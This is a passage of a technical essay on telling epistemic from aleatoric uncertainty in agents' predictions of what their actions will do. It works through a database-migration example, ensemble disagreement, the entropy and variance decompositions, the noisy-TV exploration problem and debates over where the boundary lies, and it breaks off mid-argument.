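# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in predictions of action consequences

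## What an agent can fail to know about the result of an action

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that a person might answer with the same fifty-fifty odds. One is whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, which further study of the coin will not help predict. The other is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail, which someone who speaks no Swahili can look up in a dictionary.

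"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" first named two ideas of probability. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), aleatoric probability is the stable frequency of an event, and epistemic probability is a degree of belief. Modellers later used the words for two parts of the uncertainty in a forecast, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty may not be useful when a system must make a prediction immediately. The distinction matters when the system can delay or decline the decision, or gather more information first, as software agents usually can.

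### Predicting an outcome before acting

An agent here is a program that observes a situation, acts, observes what comes back and continues from there. Many agents are now built around a language model and act by typing commands, editing files or calling other programs. Some of these actions are hard to undo. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan et al., 2026) gives the example of deleting shared resources in a company's systems. An agent therefore has reason to predict what an action would do before taking it.

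A world model predicts the results of actions. The idea goes back at least to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate module in that system learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Such a prediction assigns a probability to each outcome of a candidate action in a given situation. For the command that deletes a file, the outcomes might be that the file disappears (0.97), that the system refuses permission (0.02) and that no such file exists (0.01).

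A language world model is a language model in this role. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, express its prediction as a conditional probability, which in simplified notation is

$$P_\theta(o \mid d, h, a)$$

Here $o$ is a text that the environment might return as the next observation, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that text. The prediction conditions on a written description $d$ of the environment, the history $h$ of all observations and actions so far, and the candidate action $a$. The model is not given the actual state of the environment, only what $d$ and $h$ reveal about it.

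Prompts vary in how much they reveal about the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two language world models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, web browsers, Android phones and four other kinds of environment. Its sample prompt for a terminal lists the operating system, the free disk space, and the versions of Python, Docker and several other packages. The more such detail a prompt contains, the fewer observations remain plausible.

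The formula gives probabilities for texts, but many different texts can report the same outcome. For example, two error messages may differ only in their time stamps. The probability of failure is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all texts that report a failure. One can estimate it by drawing a hundred predicted observations and counting the failures. The resulting probabilities for the possible outcomes form the predictive distribution, which combines every source of uncertainty. These probabilities may be poor. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cautions that ordinary pretraining on text does not guarantee reliable predictions for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

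### One prediction, two situations

Suppose an agent might run a migration script, which changes the structure of a database, on a database that customers are using. The agent's world model predicts failure with probability 0.5. At least two quite different situations could produce that prediction.

In the RANDOM case, the script fails on half of all runs because a timing fault sometimes makes two operations collide. Nothing the agent can observe predicts when this will happen.

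In the UNKNOWN case, the script always fails on one version of the database software and never on the other. The agent does not know which version the server runs and considers the two equally likely.

The predictive distribution is the same in both cases: 0.5 for failure and 0.5 for success. So is its entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

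where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th outcome. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a failure probability of 0.9 gives about 0.47 bits, and 0.5 gives 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. Any other score computed from the predictive distribution alone will also come out equal for the two cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman demonstrate this with a coin of unknown bias. A predictor that considers every bias equally likely arrives at a probability of 1/2 for heads, and so does a predictor that is certain the coin is fair.

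The two cases differ in what the agent believes about $q$, the true probability that the script fails on this particular database. A second-order distribution describes these beliefs. In the RANDOM case, an agent that understands the timing fault assigns all of its probability to $q = 0.5$. In the UNKNOWN case, the agent assigns half to $q = 0$ and half to $q = 1$. The predicted probability of failure is the mean of this distribution, which is 0.5 in the RANDOM case and $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in the UNKNOWN case.

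Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if the agent knew $q$, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing $q$. *JUCAL* (2026) uses much the same condition, under which someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several outcomes were still possible. In the RANDOM case, learning $q$ gives the agent no new information, and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. In the UNKNOWN case, learning $q$ tells the agent whether the script will fail or work, so the entropy drops to zero.

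Most real cases will lie somewhere in between. Suppose the script fails on 90 per cent of runs on one version and 10 per cent on the other.

| Case | Belief about $q$ | Predicted failure | Entropy of the prediction | Entropy once $q$ is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| UNKNOWN | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mixed | 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

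In the mixed case, a little under half of the uncertainty is aleatoric when measured in bits, as in the standard entropy decomposition. However, the values in the table's second column are assumed, and determining them is the difficult part. A world model that returns "0.5" gives only an average, and infinitely many second-order distributions have that same average.

### Hidden state as apparent randomness

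Nothing about the database in the UNKNOWN case is random. Given the version, the outcome follows. The agent's prediction is uncertain only because the version is part of the environment's state and absent from the agent's history. If $s$ stands for the state, the prediction is

$$P(\text{fail} \mid h, a) = \sum_s P(\text{fail} \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid h)$$

With two possible versions this is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5$. The first factor in each product describes the database and is always 0 or 1. All of the uncertainty is in the second factor, which describes what the agent can infer from its history. A card game works the same way. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of an agent that has mastered the rules but cannot see the deck. The order of the cards already determines the next draw, but the draw looks random to the agent.

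Learning from records does not solve this problem if the records have the same gap. Suppose a company has logged a thousand runs of the script, half on each version, and the log shows 500 failures but omits the version. A model trained on this log will predict a 0.5 chance of failure, and another thousand entries of the same kind will only confirm that figure. The model cannot distinguish the UNKNOWN case from the RANDOM one. If the log also recorded the version, every failure in it would be predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the same point with two overlapping classes of data that separate completely once a second feature is available.

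The phrase "true probability" is ambiguous here. It can refer to how often the script fails among all databases that fit the agent's description. The script fails on half of them, and an agent that knows this has nothing left to learn about the frequency, so the uncertainty in the UNKNOWN case is aleatoric. The phrase can also refer to the one database at hand, for which the probability is 0 or 1, so the uncertainty is epistemic. The definition of $q$ above uses the second reading because the agent has to decide about this database, not an average one, but a good part of the literature uses the first.

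A similar doubt applies to the RANDOM case, because computers are largely deterministic and someone with a complete record of the processor's activity might foresee the collision. *Learning to track environment state via predictive autoencoding* (2021) notes that a fully deterministic environment can have so many parts, or such complicated rules, that it appears stochastic to an agent without an adequate model or enough computing power; people often have to model chaotic systems as stochastic anyway. The RANDOM case is random for the agent because, by stipulation, nothing the agent can observe carries any information about the fault. Formal models differ on whether the environment itself is random. Li and colleagues let the environment's next state be partly random, whereas *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) defines the next state as a fixed function of the present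 state and the action. In both, the agent cannot see the state.

Agents in ordinary computer systems normally face hidden state. Li and colleagues point out that a company's workspace may include millions of files, plus configurations and logs, and no prompt can hold all of that. A summary made in advance may leave out the record that determines the outcome. An agent's own actions can also create hidden state. Long and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes a file and prints nothing. The history hardly shows the change, and a later attempt to read the file produces an error.

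Li and colleagues also offer some evidence of how much the missing state affects performance. They let a language world model send read-only queries to the real system before predicting, and used its predictions to choose among candidate plans. Across three benchmarks for software agents, task success was on average 40 percentage points higher than with a world model that predicted from a single prompt. Their system could also run code to construct the predicted text, so the queries may not account for the whole improvement. Still, a gap that large would be hard to explain if most of the errors had come from real randomness.

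An agent may know the server's version and still not know how the script behaves on it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme, Kumar et al., 2021) shows that, for an agent that learns by trial and error, not knowing the rules is much like not knowing part of the state. When such an agent has trained under a limited set of conditions and then meets new ones, a problem whose state it can fully observe becomes one with hidden state, because it cannot observe which rules now apply. The agent can find a version number with a read-only query, but it may need documentation or a test run to learn an unknown rule.

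### Ambiguity in the request

An agent can also be unsure what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for "the migration on the customer database" when the company has two such databases, a live one and a copy for testing. This is uncertainty about which action to take, and it doesn't affect the prediction of what a given action will do. The probability that the migration script fails on the test copy is the same whichever database the user meant.

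Papers on language models nevertheless often classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty. An influential source for this usage is *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023), which gives the example "Who is the president of this country?" A model cannot answer that question however much it learns about politics. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise argues that ambiguity is inherently aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it. The argument works for a model that must answer from the prompt alone. But an agent that can ask "which country?" removes the uncertainty with one question, so the case looks more like the Swahili word than the coin. The usage is also not uniform, since an earlier survey, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification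 of Large Language Models* (2024), illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with tomorrow's temperature, which is randomness in an outcome.

The shared label "aleatoric uncertainty" can mislead in practice. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list the possible readings of a question, then computes the entropy over those readings. The paper presents the result as an estimate of the part of aleatoric uncertainty that ambiguity causes, and explicitly sets other parts aside. An unambiguous request to run the script in the RANDOM case has only one reading, so its score should be zero, although the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. That score is correct for what the method is meant to estimate, but someone could take an aleatoric uncertainty of zero to mean that the script's outcome isn't random.

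Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, treat the unknown task as a source of its own, neither strictly aleatoric nor strictly epistemic. They write the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over the tasks $t$ that the user may have in mind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\, P(t \mid x)\, dt$$

This has the same form as the sum over hidden states, with the user's intention replacing the server's version, which may be why the two are easy to confuse. But the agent can get the version from the server, while only the user can say which database they meant. Such ambiguity is not rare. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56 per cent of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous.

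### What the disagreement is about

Researchers disagree about even the simple UNKNOWN case. Kirchhof and colleagues discuss a belief split between the probabilities 0 and 1, and find that its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement among models, but almost zero if measured by how many models remain plausible. Researchers also disagree about the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, contradicts the common way of measuring it; what an agent can reduce depends on its acquisition class, the set of ways it can get more data. Some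 researchers hold that repeated outcomes of the same situation can reveal the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty, but single outcomes cannot. Others would drop the two labels and ask only how much a further observation would improve the decision. Whether language-model agents behave as any of these views would require is a separate, empirical question. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested twelve models on questions whose answers nobody could know in advance, so the right response was to decline. When given the most evidence, the models committed to an answer 42.5 per cent of the time.

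## The case for separating the two by disagreement among models

More than one model will usually fit the same records. Suppose several models predict the result of the migration script, and all of them match the company's past runs equally well. They will give similar failure probabilities for a server much like those in the records, because a model with a very different figure would have fitted the records badly. But their predictions can differ widely for a server unlike any in the records, because the records don't constrain them there. The Bayesian view treats this disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

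A Bayesian predictor does not pick a single best model. It gives each candidate model $k$ a weight $w_k$, the probability that $k$ is the right model given the data, and predicts with the weighted average

$$\bar p(y) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)$$

where $p_k(y)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to outcome $y$. The weights and the individual predictions together form a second-order distribution. As data accumulate, Bayes' rule moves weight towards the models that predicted them well, so the models that keep any weight increasingly agree about the situations that the data cover.

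A neural network has too many possible parameter settings to average over them all, so researchers approximate the Bayesian average with an ensemble, often of about five equally weighted networks. Each network starts from different random parameters, and many designs also train each one on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the records. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) gives the intuition that the networks' predictions differ on inputs they have never seen and converge once those inputs enter the training data.

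### Deriving the decomposition

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

Replacing the first $\bar p(y)$ with its definition as a weighted average gives

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k w_k \sum_y p_k(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

The logarithm can then be split, since $\log_2 \bar p(y) = \log_2 p_k(y) - \log_2 \frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}$. This yields two sums:

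$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k \sum_y p_k(y)\log_2 \frac{p_k(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which is the expected uncertainty that would remain if the right model were known. The epistemic term measures how far the individual predictions lie from their average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all models with nonzero weight give the same probabilities.

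The epistemic term is also the mutual information between the outcome and the model. Because mutual information is symmetric, the term equals the amount by which seeing the outcome should reduce the predictor's uncertainty about which model is right. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use this equality to decide which data to collect. On this account, an observation is worth making to the extent that the plausible models disagree in advance about its result.

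Variance splits in a similar way, which is convenient for outcomes that are quantities, such as a running time or a robot's position. Let $m_k$ and $v_k$ be the mean and variance of the outcome under model $k$, and let $\bar m$ be the weighted average of the means. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Under model $k$, the mean of the square is therefore $v_k + m_k^2$. Averaging this over the models and subtracting $\bar m^2$ gives

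$$\text{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k v_k}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k m_k^2 - \bar m^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic term is the variance of the models' means. Statisticians know this identity as the law of total variance.

### Three ways to reach 0.5

If two equally weighted models have an average failure probability of 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit whatever each model predicts. With failure coded as 1 and success as 0, a failure probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so the total variance is 0.25.

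| The two models' failure probabilities | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) | Aleatoric (variance) | Epistemic (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The rows correspond to the RANDOM, UNKNOWN and mixed cases. In each row, the aleatoric figure in bits is the average of the two models' entropies, and the epistemic figure is the rest of the 1 bit. Entropy and variance give the same split in the RANDOM and UNKNOWN cases but not in the mixed case, where the aleatoric share is 47 per cent in bits and 36 per cent in variance. How much of the uncertainty is epistemic therefore depends on the measure chosen.

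A trial run on an identical copy of the database shows what the epistemic figures mean. A failed run teaches the agent nothing if the models both predict a failure probability of 0.5, and it eliminates one model if they predict 0 and 1. If they predict 0.1 and 0.9, a failed run raises the weight of the second model from 0.5 to 0.9. The entropy of the weights then falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and this drop of 0.53 bits is the epistemic term in the table. The predicted failure probability for the next run becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which has an entropy of 0.68 bits. The aleatoric part of that is still 0.47 bits, while the epistemic part has fallen from 0.53 to 0.21.

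These figures depend on having models that represent the rival hypotheses. If an ensemble were trained on the company log without version numbers, its members would all predict 0.5, and the decomposition would count the uncertainty in the UNKNOWN case as aleatoric.

### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

Depeweg and colleagues applied the decomposition to a neural network that predicts how a system responds to an action. The network computes

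$$y = f(x, z; W) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the state and action, $W$ is the network's weights, $\varepsilon$ is ordinary measurement noise, and $z$ is a random number given to the network as an extra input. Training produces a distribution over $W$. If one draws a single set of weights and runs the network many times with fresh values of $z$, the spread of the outcomes is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the distribution of outcomes changes from one set of weights to another. The extra input lets the network model noise with a complicated shape, such as an outcome that lands in one of two separate places. Because $z$ represents unobserved features, the effect of an unrecorded software version would again count as noise.

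In a test with a known curve, the noise varied along the curve and the 750 data points left gaps. The epistemic term was high in the gaps, as it should be, but total uncertainty did not distinguish them. Another test used a simulated system that returns the agent to the start if it crosses one of the boundaries. The epistemic term peaked near that boundary rather than in the corner with the fewest data. This was because the behaviour near the boundary was harder to learn, which a simple count of past visits would not have shown.

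The team then let the network select its own training data for 150 rounds. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty gave better predictions than selecting by total uncertainty on the system with the boundary (an average test log-likelihood of 1.18 against 0.57, where higher is better) and on the curve with varying noise (−1.79 against −1.92). The two rules did about equally well on a third problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the results differ. If noise is equally strong everywhere, differences in total uncertainty mainly reflect differences in epistemic uncertainty, so an agent can explore without separating the two. If noise varies from state to state, total uncertainty directs the agent towards noisy states where the model has little left to learn.

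Depeweg and colleagues also used the split to choose actions. Their controller minimises expected cost plus a penalty at each step:

$$\sqrt{\beta^2\, V_{\text{epistemic}} + \gamma^2\, V_{\text{aleatoric}}}$$

where the two $V$ terms are the parts of the variance of the cost, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. The epistemic penalty has a precise justification. A controller tuned on a model may do worse in reality because the model is wrong. If the real system is itself a draw from the distribution over models, the expected squared gap between the real average cost and the predicted one equals the epistemic variance. A high $\beta$ thus keeps the controller where its predictions deserve trust, and a high $\gamma$ keeps it where costs are steady.

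The best penalties for uncertainty differed between the two simulators. On a benchmark modelled on industrial plants, penalising epistemic uncertainty alone gave the best balance between cost and model error, and adding a penalty for noise made the results worse. On a wind-turbine simulator, the best controllers penalised noise heavily, which makes sense where turbulence drives up costs. A single penalty on total uncertainty cannot weight the two kinds of uncertainty differently for each simulator.

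The accuracy of the split depends on how well the training method approximates the distribution of plausible weights. Depeweg and colleagues found that one setting of their method gave a split close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but more exact way of sampling those weights, while other settings did not. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) examined the same kind of network and found that a common training method fit the data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately, so a good fit does not guarantee an accurate split.

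### Probabilistic ensembles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS ("probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling"), a simpler system that became a standard starting point. Five networks each take a state and an action and predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents noise, and differences among the networks represent ignorance. Training rewards each network for giving high probability to observed outcomes, so a network that predicts too little variance gets a worse score when an outcome falls far from its mean.

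PETS evaluates a plan by simulating twenty futures. In one version, each future uses a single network throughout, because the true rules do not change halfway through. The variance among futures from one network, averaged over the networks, is then aleatoric, and the variance among the networks' average futures is epistemic. The planner compares many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the result and plans again.

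On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn by trial and error without a world model. Chua and colleagues also tested versions of PETS with parts removed. Across their four tasks, ensembles of probabilistic networks generally performed best, followed by a single probabilistic network, then an ensemble without noise estimates, and finally a single network without them.

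This is good evidence for modelling both kinds of uncertainty but weaker evidence for separating them, because the PETS planner averages the predicted reward over all the simulated futures and never uses the two uncertainties separately. Chua and colleagues left exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty to future work. The ranking also somewhat weakens the case for using disagreement, since a noise estimate without an ensemble did slightly better than an ensemble without a noise estimate.

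### The noisy television

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty does the most visible damage in exploration. Many agents explore using an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the agent computes for itself when the environment gives no score. One obvious bonus is the agent's prediction error, since a surprising result suggests the agent has something left to learn. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and the difficulty with random environments emerged almost immediately.

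In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. In one version, the agents outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games, although they never saw the score during training. But the researchers also showed that an agent can keep rewarding itself without making progress if it controls a source of randomness. They demonstrated this in a maze with a television that the agent could operate. The agent can't predict the random images on the screen, so it gets more reward each time it presses the remote control.

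Suppose a pixel is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability in each frame. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a test environment with such pixels, a grid of 900 cells. Half of the cells always show the same picture, and the other half show 200 fresh random pixels on each visit. Even a perfect model has an error of $\sqrt{200} \times 0.5 \approx 7.07$ in the random half, while its error in the other half can fall to zero. An agent that seeks high prediction error will go to the random half and stay there.

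Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, replaced the error with the variance among the predictions of five models:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(x,a) - \bar f(x,a) \rVert^2$$

where $f_k(x,a)$ is model $k$'s prediction for action $a$ in state $x$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of models. Every model that watches the random pixel for long enough will predict 0.5, so the models agree and the bonus disappears. If each model simply averages a bootstrap sample of $n$ frames, the variance among them is roughly $0.25/n$. That comes to 0.0025 after a hundred frames and 0.00025 after a thousand, while the squared error remains at 0.25.

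The formula also does not contain the actual outcome, so an agent can compute the disagreement before acting, whereas it learns its prediction error only afterward. This matters for actions with lasting consequences, because the agent can still choose a different action after computing the disagreement.

Pathak and colleagues report that their agent did not get stuck in environments with random dynamics, and that it matched or slightly exceeded the best earlier methods in most of the nearly deterministic Atari games they tried. They also found that a bonus for differences in the size of the models' errors did much worse. Such a bonus misses the disagreement between two models that are equally far from the truth in opposite directions.

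Pathak and colleagues also discuss a case that the simple contrast between noise and ignorance leaves out. When a robot arm pushes a bunch of keys, the motion of each key is extremely hard to predict, though not inherently random. They expect the models to converge on the average motion here too, so disagreement should fall as it does for the television. If so, disagreement tracks how much these particular models still have to learn from more data of this kind. That may be the right thing to track for exploration, but it does not test whether the world is random.

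An alternative to disagreement is learning progress, which rewards an agent for reducing its prediction error over time. The error on a random screen does not fall, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Learning progress was the earliest proposed remedy for the noisy-TV problem, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) has revived it for both noise already present in the environment and noise triggered by the agent's own action. *Curiosity-Critic* also rewards improvement in prediction, but it compares its method with earlier curiosity bonuses, visit counts and random exploration, not with ensemble disagreement, so we can't tell from its results which remedy is better.

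### Seeking disagreement and avoiding it

A planner can use the same measure of disagreement for opposite purposes. Let $\hat R(a)$ be the predicted reward of an action and $U(a)$ the models' disagreement about it. The planner then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\hat R(a) + \lambda\, U(a)$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the agent favour actions whose results it can't yet predict, which is useful during training when mistakes do little harm. If mistakes would be serious or new data are unavailable, a negative $\lambda$ is more suitable because it makes the agent avoid those actions.

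Planning requires caution because it searches for actions that the model scores highly, including those whose scores are mistakenly high. Zhang and Cui (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models*, make this point about robots that work near people, and cite earlier methods that penalise epistemic uncertainty when learning from a fixed dataset. They say that a policy has to withstand aleatoric uncertainty. Their paper is a proposal and reports no new experiments. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), which uses simulated robots, trains a world model with five prediction heads, small networks that share the rest of the model, and cuts a simulated future short when the heads disagree too much. The heads should come to agree as training proceeds, which would allow longer simulations.

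Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, use a single planner that adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty. Their main test is a maze in which three bridges cross a pool of lava. The shortest bridge is exposed to random gusts of wind, another has neither walls nor wind, and the longest has walls. An ordinary PETS planner found one workable route during training and stopped exploring. With the epistemic bonus, the agent explored much more of the maze.

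Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model. PETS sometimes took the risky route over the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58 per cent of runs. The planner with an aleatoric penalty reached it in up to 96 per cent, although too large a penalty made the agent barely move. This experiment is a stronger argument for separating the two uncertainties than the PETS results, because a bonus for total uncertainty would have drawn the exploring agent to the wind, and a penalty on total uncertainty would have discouraged it from exploring. However, the maze was designed to make that point. In another of their tests, a robot arm learned to slide a box instead of lifting it through a noisy region, but the planner used exact simulators in place of learned models. That test shows the benefit of avoiding noise once its location is known, but does not show whether a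 learned model would find it.

### Disagreement in recent world models

World models from 2025 and 2026 still use disagreement as an exploration bonus. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a driving agent without task rewards, instead rewarding it for visiting situations where several small predictors disagree. Training the predictors does not change the underlying world model, so their disagreement reflects ignorance rather than a shifting internal representation.

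*Simulus* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropy version. Its world model turns images, measurements and actions into sequences of discrete tokens, and four prediction heads each give a probability distribution for the next observation. The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the four, which is the epistemic term derived above. The agent earns this bonus in simulated futures, so it can seek out uncertain regions without using real interactions. Cohen and colleagues switched off one component at a time on eight tasks from each of two benchmarks, and found the bonus especially important. This was not obvious beforehand, because an agent with only 100,000 steps in an Atari game could waste too many of them on irrelevant novelties. But the test compared the bonus only with no bonus, so it does not show that a bonus for total uncertainty would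 have done worse.

A system described as an ensemble may not measure disagreement among models. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several predictions from one model with a random input, treats them as an ensemble and uses their spread as the exploration bonus. In the law of total variance, the spread of outcomes within a single model belongs to the aleatoric term, so a coin toss would earn the full bonus even after the model had learned the odds. The design is easier to defend when the apparent randomness comes from hidden state, the paper's intended setting, because exploring may reveal that state. On a noisy television, the bonus should have the same weakness as prediction error.

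*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests whether disagreement predicts error, using five copies of a world model trained from different random starting points. The paper reports how well disagreement ranks the predictions from least to most wrong, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. In situations like those that a policy trained for the task would visit, the correlation was 0.678. Under random actions it was 0.027, which the paper calls inconclusive. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either became less familiar. This result is in tension with the Bayesian argument, which implies that disagreement should give the clearest warning where the data run out. Within this family of models, combining disagreement with a score for how close an input lies to the training data ranked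 the errors better than disagreement alone.

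## The view that the boundary depends on the model and the available data

The uncertainty in the UNKNOWN case is aleatoric in a model that omits the database version and epistemic in one that includes the version as an unknown quantity, although both models describe the same server. One response is that neither model is mistaken, because the labels describe uncertainty within a model rather than a feature of the world.

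Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) took this position in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper for engineers who estimate the risk that a structure will fail. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller sees no such possibility.

A later textbook by Der Kiureghian, *Structural and System Reliability*, gives the example of wind speed on the surface of a building. Engineers who have only past measurements may treat the speed as random. If they adopt a physical model that predicts the speed from atmospheric conditions, at least part of the uncertainty becomes epistemic.

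Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still recommend classifying the uncertainties within a model as epistemic or aleatoric, both because this shows which ones the modeller could reduce and because epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose an agent plans to run the migration script on three copies of the database, all on the same version. The predicted failure probability for each copy is 0.5 in both the RANDOM and the UNKNOWN case. In the RANDOM case, the timing fault occurs independently in each run, so the probability that all three fail is $0.5^3 = 0.125$. In the UNKNOWN case, either all three runs fail or none do, so that probability is 0.5. An agent that treated the UNKNOWN case as RANDOM would underestimate the risk of all three runs failing by a factor of four.

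### What no observer could predict

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to a coin toss. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, though most people regard it as random. Uncertainty that is aleatoric in a model containing only heads and tails becomes epistemic when the model includes the coin's motion.

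The RANDOM case works the same way. A full trace of the scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which operation runs when, would reveal the coming collision, so 0.5 is the true probability only under a description that omits the scheduler. An agent will seldom have the trace in time, because much of it is produced during the run, so the agent can still sensibly call the uncertainty aleatoric. That label would be a poor one for an engineer who can record and replay the scheduler's decisions.

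*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining aleatoric uncertainty as what remains even under perfect knowledge. An outcome would meet this standard only if it were unpredictable even to an observer with unlimited computing power who knew every law of nature and the complete state of the world just before the action. Radioactive decay is the usual candidate. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in an atom's present state determines when it will decay. The main rival theory with hidden causes does not let anyone observe those causes well enough to predict the decay. If a script's result depended on a random-number generator driven by such decays, it would be random for every observer.

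The boundary also depends on computing power, because data alone may not be enough. Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, imagines a program that prints 0 or 1, either by calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi or by drawing on a physical source of entropy. Only the second method would give varying results when the program is run again, but a user who doesn't know how the program works is uncertain about the next output in both cases. Fowlie concludes that a probability always expresses a degree of belief, whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

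Not all engineers accept that the distinction is relative. Li argues in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty have different origins and meanings. In the case of wind, aleatory uncertainty comes from the randomness of the wind itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from our imperfect models of it. Li may well be right about the wind, but the relative definition is more useful for deciding what to do. An agent cannot tell from its own records whether a failure came from quantum noise or from an unrecorded scheduler decision, and it would respond to both in the same way.

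The boundary is also less arbitrary than this view may make it sound. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) points out that the analyst chooses where to draw the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but not whether either kind is irreducible. Once a model is in place, whether a given source of data would reduce an uncertainty is a matter of fact.

### A case that the usual data cannot settle

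Textbook definitions of epistemic uncertainty as "reducible with more data" usually don't specify which data. Young shows that this omission leads to a contradiction. The proof uses an input $X$ with two values, or regions, and a hidden bit $J$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $X=0$ the outcome is a fair coin toss independent of $J$, and at $X=1$ the outcome equals $J$. All the training data come from $X=0$, and the task is to predict an outcome at $X=1$.

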